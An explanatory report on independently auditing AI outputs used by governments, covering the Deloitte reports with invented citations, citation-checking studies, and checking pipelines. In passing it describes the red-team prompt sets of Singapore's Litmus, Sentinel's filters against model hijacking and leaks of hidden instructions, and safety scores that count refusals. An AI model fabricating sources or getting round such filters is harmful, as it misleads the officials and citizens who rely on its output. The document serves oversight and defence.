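# Sovereign audit layers for government AI: how model outputs could be independently verified, and by whom

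## What a sovereign audit layer is and why it has been proposed

A sovereign audit layer is a proposed system, under a government's own control, that checks what artificial intelligence (AI) models produce for that government, before or after officials rely on it. It would check where the text came from, whether its claims are true and rest on real sources, and whether its stated confidence is justified. Interest in these checks has grown as officials have started using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for summaries, briefings and draft decisions. Language models sometimes produce invented facts and references that look real, and at least two governments have paid for reports that appear to contain them.

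### Two government reports with invented references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which an IT system automatically penalises people on welfare. The contract, worth about A$440,000, was for an "independent assurance review". Assurance is any process that gives a third party grounds to trust a claim about a system. In this case, Deloitte had to check whether the rules in the software matched the law and policy behind them. People's incomes depended on those rules. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined payments that agencies had cancelled under the same framework and, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review*, concluded that the cancellations were not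 lawful.

Deloitte delivered a short Statement of Assurance on 18 June 2025 and a 237-page final report dated 4 July. Before the final report, an email of 1 July, which DEWR later released, proposed that the department send any edits by the close of business the next day. The errors remained, and Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found them after publication. Rudge had read that a colleague, the constitutional lawyer Lisa Burton Crawford, had written a book Rudge had never heard of, and thought it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*; the sum is in US dollars).

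Rudge alerted the press, and a journalist's questions reached the department on 22 August. The questions appear in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, a set of letters made public under freedom of information law. The report cited one nonexistent Crawford book on five pages and a second on another page. It also cited a 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist. It gave the wrong title for a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney about the conditions that governments attach to social security, and cited that article to support a point about modular software design. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

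DEWR's Deputy Secretary, Tania Rishniw, forwarded the questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day. Rishniw's formal letter of 8 September shows that DEWR had known little about how Deloitte used AI. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use particular AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and had told the Department of Finance that these uses probably contributed to the errors. It had also told Finance that DEWR knew the cause. Rishniw denied this, saying that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI. Rishniw asked the firm to correct the record and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

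Deloitte repaid less than a quarter of the contract's value, as the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) pointed out. The release also said that Finance officials had told a Senate hearing they learned of the errors from the media. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department's head and accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

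The department described the errors more mildly in public than in private. In the September letter, Rishniw warned that they "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations". On the report's web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), DEWR said the new version addressed "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes and noted that the reference list had been rewritten. DEWR replaced the report with another corrected version on 3 February 2026.

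Deloitte has maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations stand. This has some merit, because the review was mostly about whether coded rules matched the law, and an invented book does not change what the code does. But the original Statement of Assurance, which DEWR published as *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, lists a review of academic literature among the reviewers' methods and cites the nonexistent Crawford book in the footnote to that line. A reader who discovers this cannot tell from the text alone which of the other methods to believe.

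A second case emerged within weeks, involving a 526-page Deloitte report on the health workforce that the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had released in May 2025. The province paid just under $1.6 million for it. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the report cited made-up papers to support cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they had never done. One of them, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of the six supposed co-authors. Deloitte Canada said that it had used AI "selectively" to support a small number of citations, that it was correcting them, and that the findings were unaffected. In both countries, an outsider caught the problem after the government had published the report.

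### Why a language model can write a false claim fluently

A language model writes by prediction. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole passage of *n* tokens is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

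Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training first adjusts the model to assign high probability to text that people wrote. Later training rewards answers that graders rate as good or that pass automatic tests, which makes correct answers more likely. After both stages, the formula still has no term for whether a statement is true.

This often does not matter, because on well-covered subjects the most likely continuation is also the true one. But training text contains many footnotes and very little about which specialist books exist on a subject like Australian welfare law, so a footnote that a model writes on that subject may look right and cite a book that does not exist. The false Crawford reference fits this pattern. It joined a real professor's name to a subject close to her own and a title resembling those of her blog posts, then added a publisher,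 a year and page numbers. The same calculation produces the grammar and the content, so the polish of a sentence is no evidence that it is true. Such fabrication is usually called hallucination, as AP (2025) notes in its report on the Australian case.

Invented references are hard to spot for the same reason. *Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter in *The Lancet* about biomedical papers, notes that such references often have correct formatting, the names of real researchers and plausible dates. Earlier studies cited in the letter put the fabricated share of model-written biomedical references at 30% to 69%.

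Those figures do not apply to every current tool. Many products now search for documents first and give the model the retrieved text to work from. Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from such research tools and concluded, in line with other studies, that the tools almost never invent a source, because ordinary code rather than the model confirms each citation. They still cite real papers for claims those papers do not support, which is harder to spot. A government that bought these tools would therefore avoid most invented books but would still face the problem seen in the Carney footnote.

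### A count of 194 citations

Amartya Kumar and Riya Nalwa, who founded the Oryx Centre, checked by hand whether the citations in 30 AI-generated research briefings supported the claims they were attached to. They opened all 194 citations and compared each claim with its source. Kumar (2026) reports the results in *Who checks the machine?*

| Verdict | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broken: the page had moved or the source never existed | 95 | 49% |
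| The source supports the claim | 50 | 26% |
| Unverifiable: the checkers could not settle it | 31 | 16% |
| The source is real but differs from the claim | 17 | 9% |
| No link | 1 | under 1% |

The checkers could confirm only a quarter of the citations. If every unverifiable citation had turned out to be sound, the share would rise to 81 of 194, or 42%. Of the 67 citations where the checkers could compare the claim with its source, 50, or 75%, were sound. Most of the failures therefore occurred because the checkers could not get to a source.

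Kumar writes that the system behind the briefings had never opened a source, so many dead links are to be expected. Tay's evidence suggests that a tool that retrieves real documents would produce far fewer. The "broken" category also combines fabricated sources with pages that have moved, and links in human-written documents break too. Isolating the share due to AI would require the failure rate of comparable briefings from before language models, which this count does not include. The sample is also small, at thirty briefings, and consists of research briefings rather than papers from a ministry's files. Such results can vary widely. In the same centre's earlier pilot, only 5 of 66 citations (8%) across 10 briefs led to a source that fully supported them (Kumar, 2026, *Not wrong. Just untraceable*). Kumar and Nalwa campaign for verification and gave the verdicts themselves, but they have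 published every citation with its verdict, so a sceptic can at least repeat the work.

The 17 mismatches and 31 unverifiable cases are probably the most useful part of the count for a government, since better retrieval will not necessarily remove them. Kumar worries most about the unverifiable citations, because they look identical to sound ones and can pass from one briefing into the next, whereas a dead link is obvious to anyone who clicks on it. Kumar proposes printing the verdict beside each claim, even when the verdict is "not established". By Kumar's account, two people at the centre spent weeks on 194 citations, which suggests that this would take more than the honesty Kumar says is enough. A ministry that reads thirty briefings a day could not work this way without substantial automation or a way to choose which claims to check.

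### What the layer would check

Kumar calls the person who clicks the link the "verification layer" and complains that no AI law requires one. A sovereign audit layer would make that person's job a permanent function of government. No law or technical standard appears to define the term "sovereign audit layer", so this report uses it as a working label. A few other terms also need defining.

An *output* is anything a model returns that officials or citizens may rely on, such as a briefing, an answer, a risk score or a draft decision. A *claim* is one statement within an output that someone can check separately. The *agency* is the public body that uses the output, and the *supplier* is the company that provides the model, the application or the AI-assisted report. The *operator* is the institution that runs the audit layer. A *checker* is a person, a program or another model that judges an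 output. In the Australian case, DEWR was the agency and Deloitte was the supplier. There was no operator, and the checker was an academic who happened to know the field.

The layer would look at provenance, accuracy and uncertainty. Provenance is evidence of which model and version produced an output, and from which prompt and documents. DEWR had no such evidence. It learned two months after delivery, from a copy of someone else's letter, that a language model had been used on the footnotes.

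Accuracy covers both whether a claim is true and whether it has source support, meaning that the cited source exists and contains the claim. A claim can meet one test without the other, as when a true statement cites an invented source or a false one accurately repeats an error in a real source. A reviewer can check the Crawford references in a library catalogue, but checking the Carney reference requires reading the article and understanding its argument, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

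Uncertainty concerns whether a system's stated confidence matches its actual reliability, which is called calibration. If a system attaches "90% confident" to a hundred claims, about ninety of them should be true. Most briefings use words like "likely" and "clearly" instead of percentages, or make flat assertions with footnotes, which readers will reasonably take as nearly certain. A mostly accurate output can still mislead if its weak claims sound as firm as its strong ones.

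### How it differs from testing and from safety audits

Agencies and suppliers commonly test an AI system before they deploy it, by running it on sample tasks and scoring the results. The score is an average, so even an accurate one does not help an official find the false claims in a particular briefing. Suppose testing shows that 2% of a system's claims are false, and a briefing contains 40 claims. If errors fall independently, the chance that the briefing contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. A test at launch also does not cover new uses that staff later find for the tool, as Deloitte's staff did with the citations.

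There is still a serious case for focusing on systems rather than individual outputs. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system that contributes to an official action, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards. Caputo argues this partly on the grounds that one evaluation can serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the volume of government work. Output checks lack this advantage, at least when people do them. The two approaches complement each other reasonably well. A dossier can show where a system tends to fail, which helps an operator choose which outputs to check, and errors found in real outputs would show whether the evaluation was any good.

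Safety audits of AI companies instead assess whether a developer's models could cause serious harm and whether its safeguards work. A company could pass one even if its model invented a footnote in a welfare report. These audits do, however, offer experience with the problem of independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. In the strict sense, an audit is the form of assurance in which an independent party judges something against stated criteria. Deloitte's review had the word "independent" in its title, but Deloitte's own Chief Risk Officer directed the later "independent review" of its errors.

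### What "sovereign" means

"Sovereign AI" usually refers to national models, chips and data centres. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found the term poorly specified and distinguished two senses. Some people use sovereignty to mean self-sufficiency, the ability to develop AI without foreign help, which the authors consider practically impossible. Others use it to mean control, with more say over the parts of the supply chain and continued access to models and infrastructure, whoever built them.

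There is now a large market for technology described as "sovereign". By June 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries. Microsoft sells a cloud service that lets a government keep its encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and revoke access at any time. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such offerings often change the form of dependence on American companies without ending it. They note that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, a promise that makes sense only if American law can still apply to those services.

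For an audit layer, the sense of sovereignty that matters is control. A government has control when its own officials decide what gets checked and by what criteria, and hold the records and verdicts. The layer could examine a foreign model's outputs and might even run on rented foreign servers, although the encryption example suggests how much would then depend on who keeps the keys. Self-sufficiency does not guarantee this control. Chau (2026) argues in *Sovereign AI* that a country can host the infrastructure and still be unable to govern how AI systems behave in real work. In a small example from the Australian letters, the AI tools that DEWR had approved for the code analysis ran under the department's own licence and on its own hosting, but the bad citations came from tasks outside that agreement. Aneja (2026) makes a related case in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, arguing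 that India needs to measure the technology's impact properly and manage its dependence on others.

### How much government AI use there is

A 2020 executive order first required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* recounts. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) now compiles the lists. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Caputo notes that 445 of these uses, about one in eight, are "high-impact". Federal policy allows an agency to operate a high-impact use only if it follows minimum risk-management practices.

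The total overstates current use. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 entries had reached deployment or a pilot, and the rest were at earlier stages. Some of the growth also reflects better record-keeping. When FedScoop asked whether the rise came from new uses or improved reporting, the Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter answered that it was "probably both and also NASA", as NASA's list had grown sharply.

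In another respect the total is too low. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they have uses of common commercial software instead of listing each one, unless a use is high-impact. If an official asks an off-the-shelf assistant to summarise a consultation, the inventory may therefore have no separate entry for it, and the same may well be true if a consultant does so before sending in a report. The entries also don't record volume. A summarisation tool counts once, whether it produces ten summaries a year or ten thousand a day.

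## How an output passes through the layer

An audit layer has to deal with one document at a time, unlike an inventory, which describes systems. The example below follows a single briefing through the layer. The briefing and its numbers are invented.

### One briefing, from request to minister

A minister must decide by the end of the day whether to extend a home-heating grant for another winter. An official asks the department's AI assistant for a two-page briefing, and the draft contains 40 claims. Thirty cite a document, eight are figures the assistant calculated from departmental data, and two are forecasts with no source.

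The process starts before the model writes anything. The official submits a question, along with any attached documents, the purpose of the briefing and the deadline. This produces a numbered request with a rating of how much harm an error could do. The official may get the rating wrong, for instance by describing the briefing as background reading. It is worse if no request exists, because the official used a chatbot on a phone or a consultant's report arrived with AI-written text already in it. Australia has begun to address consultants' use of AI through its contracts. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a brief for a parliamentary hearing, notes that firms on two government supplier panels must now disclose any planned use of AI.

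The model then receives the question and passages that a search tool has pulled from the department's files, and returns the draft. In this example the search tool finds both last year's and this year's eligibility rules, and the model uses the old ones. It reports them accurately, so the claim is wrong even though it matches its source. GOV.UK Chat, a British chatbot that answers the public's questions from official guidance, reduces this risk by filtering and ranking pages to put current, authoritative ones first, as the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains.

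Next, the layer records the model and its version, the full prompt, the retrieved passages and the draft, ideally in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the official then pastes the draft into a word processor and rewrites a paragraph, the log no longer matches what the minister will read, so the layer has to capture the final version too.

A checking program now splits the final text into its 40 claims, looks up each cited source, compares the claim with the passage and redoes the calculations. It returns a verdict on every claim. Here it passes 35 and flags five:

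- the two forecasts, which have no source
- a take-up figure from the wrong year
- a statement that an evaluation found fewer hospital admissions, when the evaluation found no clear effect
- a sound claim that the program misread in a table

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on who answers for language-model errors, describes a common way to combine these verdicts. A program computes a score *g*, between 0 and 1, for how far the reference documents support an output, and flags the output if *g* is below a threshold τ. In the paper's example, the documents support three of four claims, so *g* = 0.75, and a threshold of 0.85 sends the output to a reviewer. The heating briefing would score 35/40 = 0.875 and pass. A 40-claim briefing with six unsupported claims (34/40 = 0.85) would also pass, even if the minister approved the proposal because of one of them.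 For long outputs, the layer should therefore keep the verdict on each claim and let a single unsupported claim stop the document if the recommendation depends on it.

The five flagged claims go to a human reviewer, with the relevant passages beside them. The reviewer corrects the take-up figure, deletes the hospital claim, clears the misread one and leaves the forecasts in with a note that they have no source. The outdated eligibility rule was among the 35 claims that passed, so the reviewer never looks at it.

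At release, the corrected text and its verdicts go to the minister's office as a briefing with two warnings on it. An aide may then condense the two pages into half a page and drop the warnings. The layer also needs a list of everyone who received the briefing, because when a benefits officer notices the old eligibility rule a week later, the people who relied on it have to be told.

### Where to put the check

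The heating briefing went through a gate, so none of it reached the minister until the checks were over. The operator could instead check a sample of outputs after release, or keep records and investigate only when someone asks.

| Placement | Delay | Cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on every output | Seconds or minutes for software, hours if a person reviews | Rises with every output | Can stop an error before anyone acts on it, if the checker detects it |
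| Sample after release | None for the reader | Depends on the sample size | Shows how often a system errs, but misses most individual errors |
| Audit on demand | None for the reader, but findings may take months | Storage for every output, plus a large cost per investigation | Helps to correct a harmful decision afterwards, if someone notices the problem |

GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Automatic checks account for only part of that time. Users found the wait acceptable, although their satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. The team is considering streaming, in which the start of an answer appears before the model has written the end. Users liked this too, but it would mean redesigning some of the guardrails, the automatic filters around the model, because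 a gate cannot check the whole answer before the user starts reading it. A ministerial briefing does not need streaming, since a ten-minute check would hardly matter in a process that takes a day.

A gate also lets through whatever its checker misses. GOV.UK Chat has guardrails before and after the model, and during the pilots they stopped all 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate answer. But its latest accuracy score was 90%, so about one answer in ten fell short of the standard for published guidance. Many of those answers were incomplete rather than false.

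Sampling is good at finding this kind of shortfall. In the larger pilot, the Government Digital Service reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand out of 23,838 questions, or about 4.5%. That is plenty for estimating an error rate, but if the sample was random, reviewers never saw about 95% of the bad answers people received.

An outside reader spotted the errors in Deloitte's welfare report, and the investigation that followed amounted to an unplanned form of audit on demand. Good records would have made it much faster, but the department would still have published the report before any investigation began. Audit on demand works best for specific complaints, such as when someone who has lost a benefit wants to know what the official had read.

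A government would probably want to use all of these placements together. Software checks are cheap enough to run on every output at the gate, and human reviewers can check the few outputs that matter most. Checking a random sample of the rest would then show what the gate misses.

### Sorting by stakes and overruling a verdict

People cannot review every output, so the operator needs a rule for choosing which ones they see. The rule should depend on whether an error could make someone lose money or rights, how hard the decision would be to reverse, and whether anyone will read the output before it takes effect. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that human review can be relied on only if someone reads the output first. If an output takes effect directly, the system has to withhold answers more readily and the organisation has to monitor the results more closely.

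Singapore already sorts whole systems in a similar way. Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reports that IM8, the government-wide technology policy, now has several levels of controls, which agencies match to a system's risk. Sorting by system is too coarse for a general-purpose assistant, though, because the same tool may write a heating briefing and an invitation to the office party. Stakes vary even within a document, since the hospital claim supports the recommendation to extend the grant and the year the grant began does not.

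An official in a hurry has a reason to choose the lowest rating, so the operator should write the criteria itself and recheck some of the ratings.

The checks give an output one of four results. The table below shows one workable arrangement of powers, based on the principle that the agency decides what to do with an output but cannot change the verdict on it.

| Result | When it applies | Who decides | Who may overrule |
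|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The checks found no important problem | Software, under the operator's rules | The agency's responsible official, who may hold the output anyway |
| Release with a warning | A claim is uncertain, but the decision does not depend on it | The operator's reviewer | A senior reviewer, if the agency produces new evidence |
| Hold | The decision depends on a false or unsupported claim | The operator's reviewer | The minister or the agency's head, in writing, with the verdict still attached |
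| Recall | Someone finds a serious error after release | The operator | The operator's head, on appeal |

The heating briefing went out with two warnings and now faces a recall over the eligibility rules. Everyone who received the briefing would learn from the recall which claim was wrong. The recall cannot undo the minister's decision, but the agency would have to say whether the decision still makes sense without that claim.

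The power to overrule a hold is the hardest to settle. Ministers, unlike the operator's staff, answer to the public, and a false alarm could block an urgent decision during a flood. But officials will soon use an override routinely if they don't have to account for it. Requiring a name and a written reason for each override, and publishing the yearly total, would restrain them somewhat without giving a technical body a veto over an elected government.

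### Where human review fails

All of these arrangements depend on a person at some point, and people tend to accept a machine's answer even when they have evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish substantive review, in which someone examines the evidence, from ceremonial review, which amounts to a signature. The studies they surveyed repeatedly warn that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the text is fluent enough.

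A model's fluency makes its mistakes harder to spot, because reviewers often treat bad writing as a sign of misunderstanding. A junior official who misunderstands the grant rules, for example, may well write a vague paragraph about them, and an experienced colleague will notice.

Trust in an institution can have a similar effect. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) found that some users thought the answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK. Some also believed they could spot any errors. The team responded by explaining hallucination when people first open the tool. This was user research with members of the public, not a controlled experiment on officials. Still, a civil servant reading a draft from their department's own assistant, with the audit layer's tick beside each claim, has at least as much reason to trust what it says.

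The reviewer's time is also limited. Half an hour for 40 claims leaves 45 seconds for each, enough to open a link but not to read an evaluation. Sending only the five flagged claims allows six minutes each, but it steers the reviewer away from the 35 that passed, including the outdated eligibility rule. It would make sense to add a few randomly chosen claims that passed and every claim on which the recommendation depends.

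There is little evidence on what helps reviewers. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that most independent evaluations of human oversight used simulated conditions, and that researchers had rarely measured how often reviewers overrule AI systems in real use. They argue that reviewers need the source passages, information about uncertainty and clear criteria, and propose tracking review times and override rates. An override rate is hard to interpret, since a low one may mean the model is good or the reviewers are not paying attention. An operator could find out which by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

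### Litmus and Sentinel in Singapore

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) runs the nearest working example of an audit layer. It provides other public bodies with Litmus, a service that tests AI applications before launch, and Sentinel, which filters their inputs and outputs once they are live.

Litmus grew out of a pilot that Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe. The team tested two public-facing chatbots from the outside, sending prompts and reading the replies as a user would. It assembled 1,600 basic prompts designed to provoke bad answers and applied attack templates to them to produce another 33,600. GovTech's list of risks covers offensive or harmful content, unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or law, and political content that could make the public service look partisan. The score is a simple proportion:

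safety score = safe responses ÷ prompts sent

The team used a language model to detect whether the chatbot had refused to answer, and treated refusal as a proxy for safety. This is reasonable for questions that a government chatbot should never answer, but a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. Goh and colleagues accept that the score does not measure usefulness and that a perfect one does not mean zero risk. *Responsible AI* (2025), a newsletter from the United Nations Development Programme, describes a somewhat broader service that also checks for bias and reliability.

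Sentinel works on live traffic. An application sends it text through an API, a standard connection between programs, and Sentinel's filters assess the text against confidence thresholds that developers can adjust. It can flag, block or modify a harmful response before the user sees it. GovTech's documentation lists filters for obscene language, attempts to hijack the model, off-topic text and personal data, with another planned for leaks of an application's hidden instructions. Sentinel is also described there as protecting against hallucination, but none of the listed filters does this. The heating briefing is wrong about who can claim the grant, but it would pass easily because it is polite, relevant and free of personal data.

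The official who uses the output is therefore still responsible for checking the facts. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) says that human oversight applies to all AI-assisted decisions affecting citizens. Relying on human oversight again raises the problem of automation bias.

Both tools seem to be moving from experiment to routine use. In May 2025 GovTech's product pages, *Litmus* and *Sentinel*, still labelled them proofs of concept, and in August UNDP reported that agencies were piloting them. By November GovTech was advising agencies to test with Litmus and apply Sentinel before launch. Thian reports that GovTech has also built Sentinel into PlatformAI, its service for developing AI applications, so an agency that obtains a commercial model there gets the filters with it. An audit layer could do the same, since busy agencies are more likely to use a check that comes with the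 model than one they have to add.

### American, Australian and British platforms

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, runs a platform called USAi where agencies can try out models. According to FedScoop, each model first undergoes three evaluations: one of its safety, including whether it produces hate speech, one of how well it answers questions, and one in which testers attack it. Agencies can then compare models and create their own tests (FedTech, 2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has agreed to help with the evaluations through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*). More than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026, and GSA planned to add another 16 by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026). USAi has been free so far, but MeriTalk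 notes that GSA intended to start recovering its costs in fiscal year 2027, which began in October. The evaluations help agencies choose a model but do not check individual outputs.

Australia's Department of Finance runs GovAI Chat, an assistant for public servants. A trial began on 28 April 2026, and the tool has since moved to a beta trial, according to iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*. GovAI Chat keeps audit logs, which would help an investigator, but users have to judge for themselves whether a response is true. Wright, the product manager, writes that an engaged human will always be part of the process, and suggests that staff export conversations to show reviewers how AI informed their thinking. Agencies that connect their own applications to models through Finance's gateway must supply their own safeguards. A new AI Review Committee will advise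 on high-risk uses, but Finance describes the committee's advice as non-binding.

Britain's GOV.UK Chat comes closest to checking content. The Government Digital Service built the tool and also runs the checks on it. Subject experts and automated judges evaluate answers on six criteria, including whether they stick to the retrieved guidance, match the facts on GOV.UK and include everything necessary. Live monitoring flags possible problems for people to review. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the tool became available in May 2026 to users of the app, which had 563,000 registered users. Its answers are easier to check than a minister's briefing because they should all come from one body of published guidance. The heating briefing also uses evaluations, departmental data and forecasts, which may conflict.

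### Two published designs

Two papers from 2026 set out fuller sequences. Chaturvedi and colleagues derived the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework (LAAF) from their review of 122 studies. Each of its four layers has someone who must answer for it. The supplier answers for the model and its training. The developer and the agency answer for the application around it, including document search, filters and records. A qualified professional then reviews the output and may overrule it, and the agency as an organisation handles audits, incidents and complaints.

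The paper gives an example of how checks on single outputs can improve a whole system. A doctor asks an application to summarise a patient's options for blood-thinning treatment. The application answers from retrieved guidelines, cites a source for each claim and declines to answer on one risk where its confidence is low. The doctor overrules an unsupported sentence and records why. Later, an audit finds that the application keeps declining in similar cases, and the organisation reconfigures it.

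LAAF has no outside operator, however. The agency is responsible for both the review and the audit, so a sovereign audit layer would have to move at least the audit to another body. The agency has no authority over the model's supplier, though it can choose another model or rely on its contract and on regulation. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often fails at this boundary between agency and supplier. They present LAAF as a synthesis that has not yet been validated, and they limit it to outputs that a person reviews before acting. An AI agent that makes payments could complete one before anyone reviewed it, so payments would need prior approval and some way to reverse them.

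In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) are mainly concerned with the supplier. They were responding to a public dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the company's limits on military uses. They argue that a supplier can narrow a government's options by updating a model, changing what it refuses to do or withdrawing it.

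Their design has six layers and confines commercial models to one. Requests enter with a record of where the data came from, and the models return analysis that cannot trigger any action. A state-controlled "orchestration" layer decides which model gets a task, what to do if it fails and when to refer a case upwards. Further layers apply the state's rules, require human review at set points and reserve the final decision for authorised officials. The last layer keeps logs and allows a quick return to an earlier version. Staff can reject a model's output at any stage without disrupting the rest of the process.

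Wei and Shu would convert every model's output to a common format. If the heating department's supplier withdrew its model that morning, the department could then switch to another and keep the same checks and approval rules. Singapore's AI Assistant Desk similarly keeps the same security layers when third-party tools are added or removed, according to BritCham Singapore's *S’pore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*.

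Wei and Shu make a conceptual argument without an experiment and withhold the underlying methods as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot tell how well the system would work. Swapping models can also weaken the audit, because a new model makes different mistakes, which a checker tuned to the old one may miss. After every switch, and whenever a supplier updates a model used as a checker, the operator would have to remeasure the share of faulty claims the checker catches.

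## Recording which model and which documents produced an output

An operator needs a record of what ran so that it knows when the model has been switched and can remeasure its checker. Anyone who later has to explain an output needs that record too. When the benefits officer spots the old eligibility rule in the heating briefing, the department has to find out whether the search tool missed the new rule or the model ignored it. These faults have different remedies, but the department can't tell them apart from the two-page briefing alone, because it looks the same in either case.

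### What a useful record contains

| Field | What to keep | Use in the heating case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, since a product name can cover several | Shows whether the supplier had updated the model since the last test |
| System instructions | The standing text that the application places before every request | Shows whether the model had instructions to prefer newer documents |
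| Prompt | The official's question and attachments | Shows whether the question specified the coming winter |
| Retrieved documents | The passages themselves, with dates and order | Shows whether the new rules reached the model |
| Tool calls | Each program the model used, with its input and result | Shows how the assistant calculated the take-up figure |
| Settings | Length limits, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words | Allows a partial replay |
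| Output | The full draft as the model returned it | Separates the model's errors from later ones |
| Human edits | Each later version and who changed it | Shows what the official's rewritten paragraph changed |
| Time | When each step happened | Shows whether the new rules were in the files by then |

The search tool had found both sets of rules, so this record would point to the model.

In *GaleStorm™*, Young, Teske and Thornton propose a much smaller record for AI systems that audit medical bills and financial transactions. It holds the model's name and version, its confidence and reasons, a report from the hardware, and short codes computed from the input and the output. The codes save space and keep patients' details out of the log, but people can only use them to check a text they already have, not to recover retrieved passages that nobody kept.

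Commercial services may not keep even this much unless the customer asks. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers many companies' models, logging is off by default, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a page by the IT firm noze. Once a customer turns it on, the log holds inputs and outputs of up to 100 KB, and anything longer goes in a separate store that the log references. The heating briefing is far below that limit, but a prompt containing several long evaluations might exceed it. The operator would then have to preserve the log, the separate store and the link between them. Only the supplier holds some fields, so the agency needs a contract that entitles it to them.

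### Why running the prompt again is not enough

If only the prompt is kept, rerunning it may not reproduce the original output, because models usually choose tokens partly at random. Outputs can still differ when this randomness is turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times, picked the most likely token at every step, and produced 80 different outputs.

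The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A model performs a huge number of such sums, and their order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

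Engineers can remove much of this variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order, as long as the hardware and the model stay the same. They rarely will have when a government investigates a decision a year later. The supplier may have retired the model, and the department's search tool will have indexed new documents. A fault that affected the output may also have been fixed by then. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, which put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. The bug went undetected for weeks, and anyone who repeated one of those prompts after the fix would probably have found nothing wrong.

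A different answer on a second run therefore doesn't prove that someone tampered with the record, so the operator needs a way to detect tampering in the record itself.

### Hashes, signatures and an outside witness

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. If the operator stores the hash of the heating record separately, it can later recompute the hash and compare the two to see whether the record has changed. This check fails if the person who edits the record can also replace the stored hash.

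A digital signature makes that harder. The operator signs the hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. An official without the private key can no longer alter the record unnoticed, but the operator can still do so by signing a new version and discarding the old one, or can delete the record altogether.

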